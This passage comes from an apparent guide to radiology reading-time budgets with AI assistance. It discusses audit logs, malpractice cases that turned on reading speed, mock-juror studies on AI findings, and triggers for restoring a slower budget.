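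Logs can also show how often a reader disagrees with the AI. Suppose an audit finds that the software overlooks something in 2% of chest X-rays. A reader who checks 1,000 X-rays carefully should add a finding to about 20 of them. If she adds only two, she is probably not searching much beyond the software's marks. It is better to keep a separate count of the findings she removes, because a reader who hardly ever removes one may agree with the software or may be afraid to overrule it.

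Individual reading times are much harder to interpret, partly because the gap between two signed reports includes any interruptions. *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023) also found that misread cases took longer on average, so a manager who re-read only the fastest cases could overlook most of the errors.

More detailed logs have not solved this problem. Van Montfort and colleagues analysed how radiology trainees scrolled through CT scans. Neither the share of time trainees spent scrolling through most of the scan nor the share they spent on the slices with the abnormality predicted their accuracy.

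Logs are most useful for comparing a reader's average with her own earlier average for the same class of cases at the same time of day.

### Reading times in court

The same logs can become evidence in a lawsuit. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that 71.3% of American malpractice claims in radiology involve a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. But a miss alone does not prove negligence. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court that held that a radiologist can take reasonable care and still miss an abnormality that is obvious in retrospect. A patient's lawyer therefore looks for evidence of carelessness, and a short logged reading time is easy for a jury to understand.

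The best-known example is the 2020 case of a radiologist who missed bleeding around a man's brain after viewing the images for 6 minutes 27 seconds. The patient, a 64-year-old in Florida, was on blood thinners and had hit his head on a filing cabinet, according to the ACR Bulletin (2020), a publication of the American College of Radiology. He later died. During settlement talks, the lawyer for the patient's side obtained the radiologist's keystroke record and compared the viewing time with the number of images, 691. The case settled for $2 million without reaching a jury.

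Radiologists answer the claim that half a second per image is reckless in itself by saying that less than a second is normal. They often scroll through two planes at once and may skip series that duplicate others. Someone who reads 34 abdominal CT scans a day, each with 679 images, in five and a half hours of actual reading has 0.86 seconds per image. This is a good answer, but it does not show that the pace is safe, because the whole profession could be working too fast.

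A Georgia jury awarded $15.5 million in March 2025 in a case that also involved reading speed. According to Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist's quick CT read convince jury*, a radiologist working overnight from Thailand reported that the spine of a 74-year-old man who had fallen down the stairs was normal for his age. The emergency doctor removed the man's neck brace, and the man lost the use of his arms and legs. An audit showed the radiologist read two of the CT scans in about five minutes. The family's lawyer contrasted this with a New Zealand study in which the average radiologist took more than 15 minutes for both.

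That comparison is fair only if the study timed the same work, since a preliminary overnight report is usually shorter than a full one. Besides reading speed, the evidence included a second radiologist's note of possible fractures, though the defence argued that he was biased because he already knew the outcome. Carey suggests in *Teleradiology misread lawsuit results in over $15M jury award* that a recent ruling on the standard for gross negligence may also have influenced the award.

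Lawyers have used high caseloads in a similar way. Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers* describes a radiologist who paid $1 million to settle a claim that he read too many X-rays to maximise revenue. He worried about his reputation and about punitive damages, which he feared his insurance would not cover. The article also reports that Sagar Kulkarni and colleagues argue that jurors have no standard for judging keystroke records, and that a radiologist's speed has no bearing on the quality of care. They are right about the lack of a standard, but their second claim is too strong, because radiologists in experiments missed more findings when they had to hurry.

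### Jurors and AI

Lawyers can also compare the radiologist's report with the AI software's findings. Parikh and Lexa note that some hospitals store those findings permanently with the images, so a jury could later see what the radiologist overruled.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had missed the bleeding too, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The share siding with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding fell from a half to a third if participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A department that audits its normal tags would have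 such figures for its own patients.

The same research group then tested whether the order of work matters, with 282 participants. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of them judged that a radiologist had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk* acknowledges that the benefit may come from forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result rather than from the second reading itself.

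These participants read short summaries and did not deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to real trials. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) also point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some countries court-appointed experts rather than lay jurors decide such cases.

The results still matter for a time budget, because reading each scan both before and after seeing the AI's result takes longer. If the second look adds 2 minutes to a 6-minute reading, radiologists can read only three quarters as many scans in the same time. If a hospital required both looks without lengthening the budget, its log would record two hurried readings. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, says that fear of blame discourages radiologists from overruling the software, which leads to unnecessary tests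 for patients.

### When to slow the list

Before the budget takes effect, a department should decide who can suspend it. Readers should be able to slow down during a session without asking permission, as long as urgent cases still come first. A named senior radiologist should be able to restore the old budget for everyone on the same day. Preferably, this person should not be responsible for meeting the department's output targets.

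The department also needs to agree in advance on what result triggers a return to the old budget. Otherwise, staff will be tempted to explain away each bad month. For example, if colleagues blindly re-read 100 scans a month and normally have serious disagreements with the original reading in 5% of them, the department could restore the old budget after any month with 10 or more serious disagreements.

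| True rate of serious disagreements | Chance of 10 or more in a month |
|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 3% |
| 7% | 16% |
| 10% | 55% |

This rule would raise a false alarm about once every three years. It would detect a doubling of the rate within three months about 91% of the time, but would take six months on average to detect a rise from 5% to 7%. At 10 minutes per scan, the re-reading would take about 17 hours a month, plus the time to compare the reports. Re-reading fewer scans would reduce those hours, but would mean slower detection or more false alarms.

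Changes in the logs can prompt a closer look sooner. If the average time for a class of cases falls 15% below its baseline for two weeks and nothing has made the work easier, the senior radiologist should talk to the readers and order extra re-readings. A single serious miss calls for a review of that case, but it is almost no evidence about the budget's effect, because such misses also happened at the old pace.

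When a trigger is reached, the department should restore the old budget before looking for the cause. If the cause turns out to be something else, such as a new scanner or an inexperienced group of trainees, the department will have read more slowly than necessary for a few weeks, but waiting for an explanation could lead to more missed findings.

The department could sensibly review the logs after two weeks and the re-readings after three months, then both every six months, which is how often American laboratories must reassess cervical screeners' personal limits. It should also do a new review after any update to the AI software or change in the mix of cases. For breast screening, it should look at the budget again when data on interval cancers become available, after two or three years.

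Readers will cooperate with these checks only if they trust the purpose. Guérin and colleagues quote Larson and Nance's view that peer review can be used to coach people or to judge them, but not to do both well. Guérin's team kept the radiologists in their study anonymous. The participants were surprised by how often they disagreed, and began to discuss their differences. If a manager uses the same results to discipline individuals, colleagues will probably stop reporting one another's misses, and the recorded error rate will fall.
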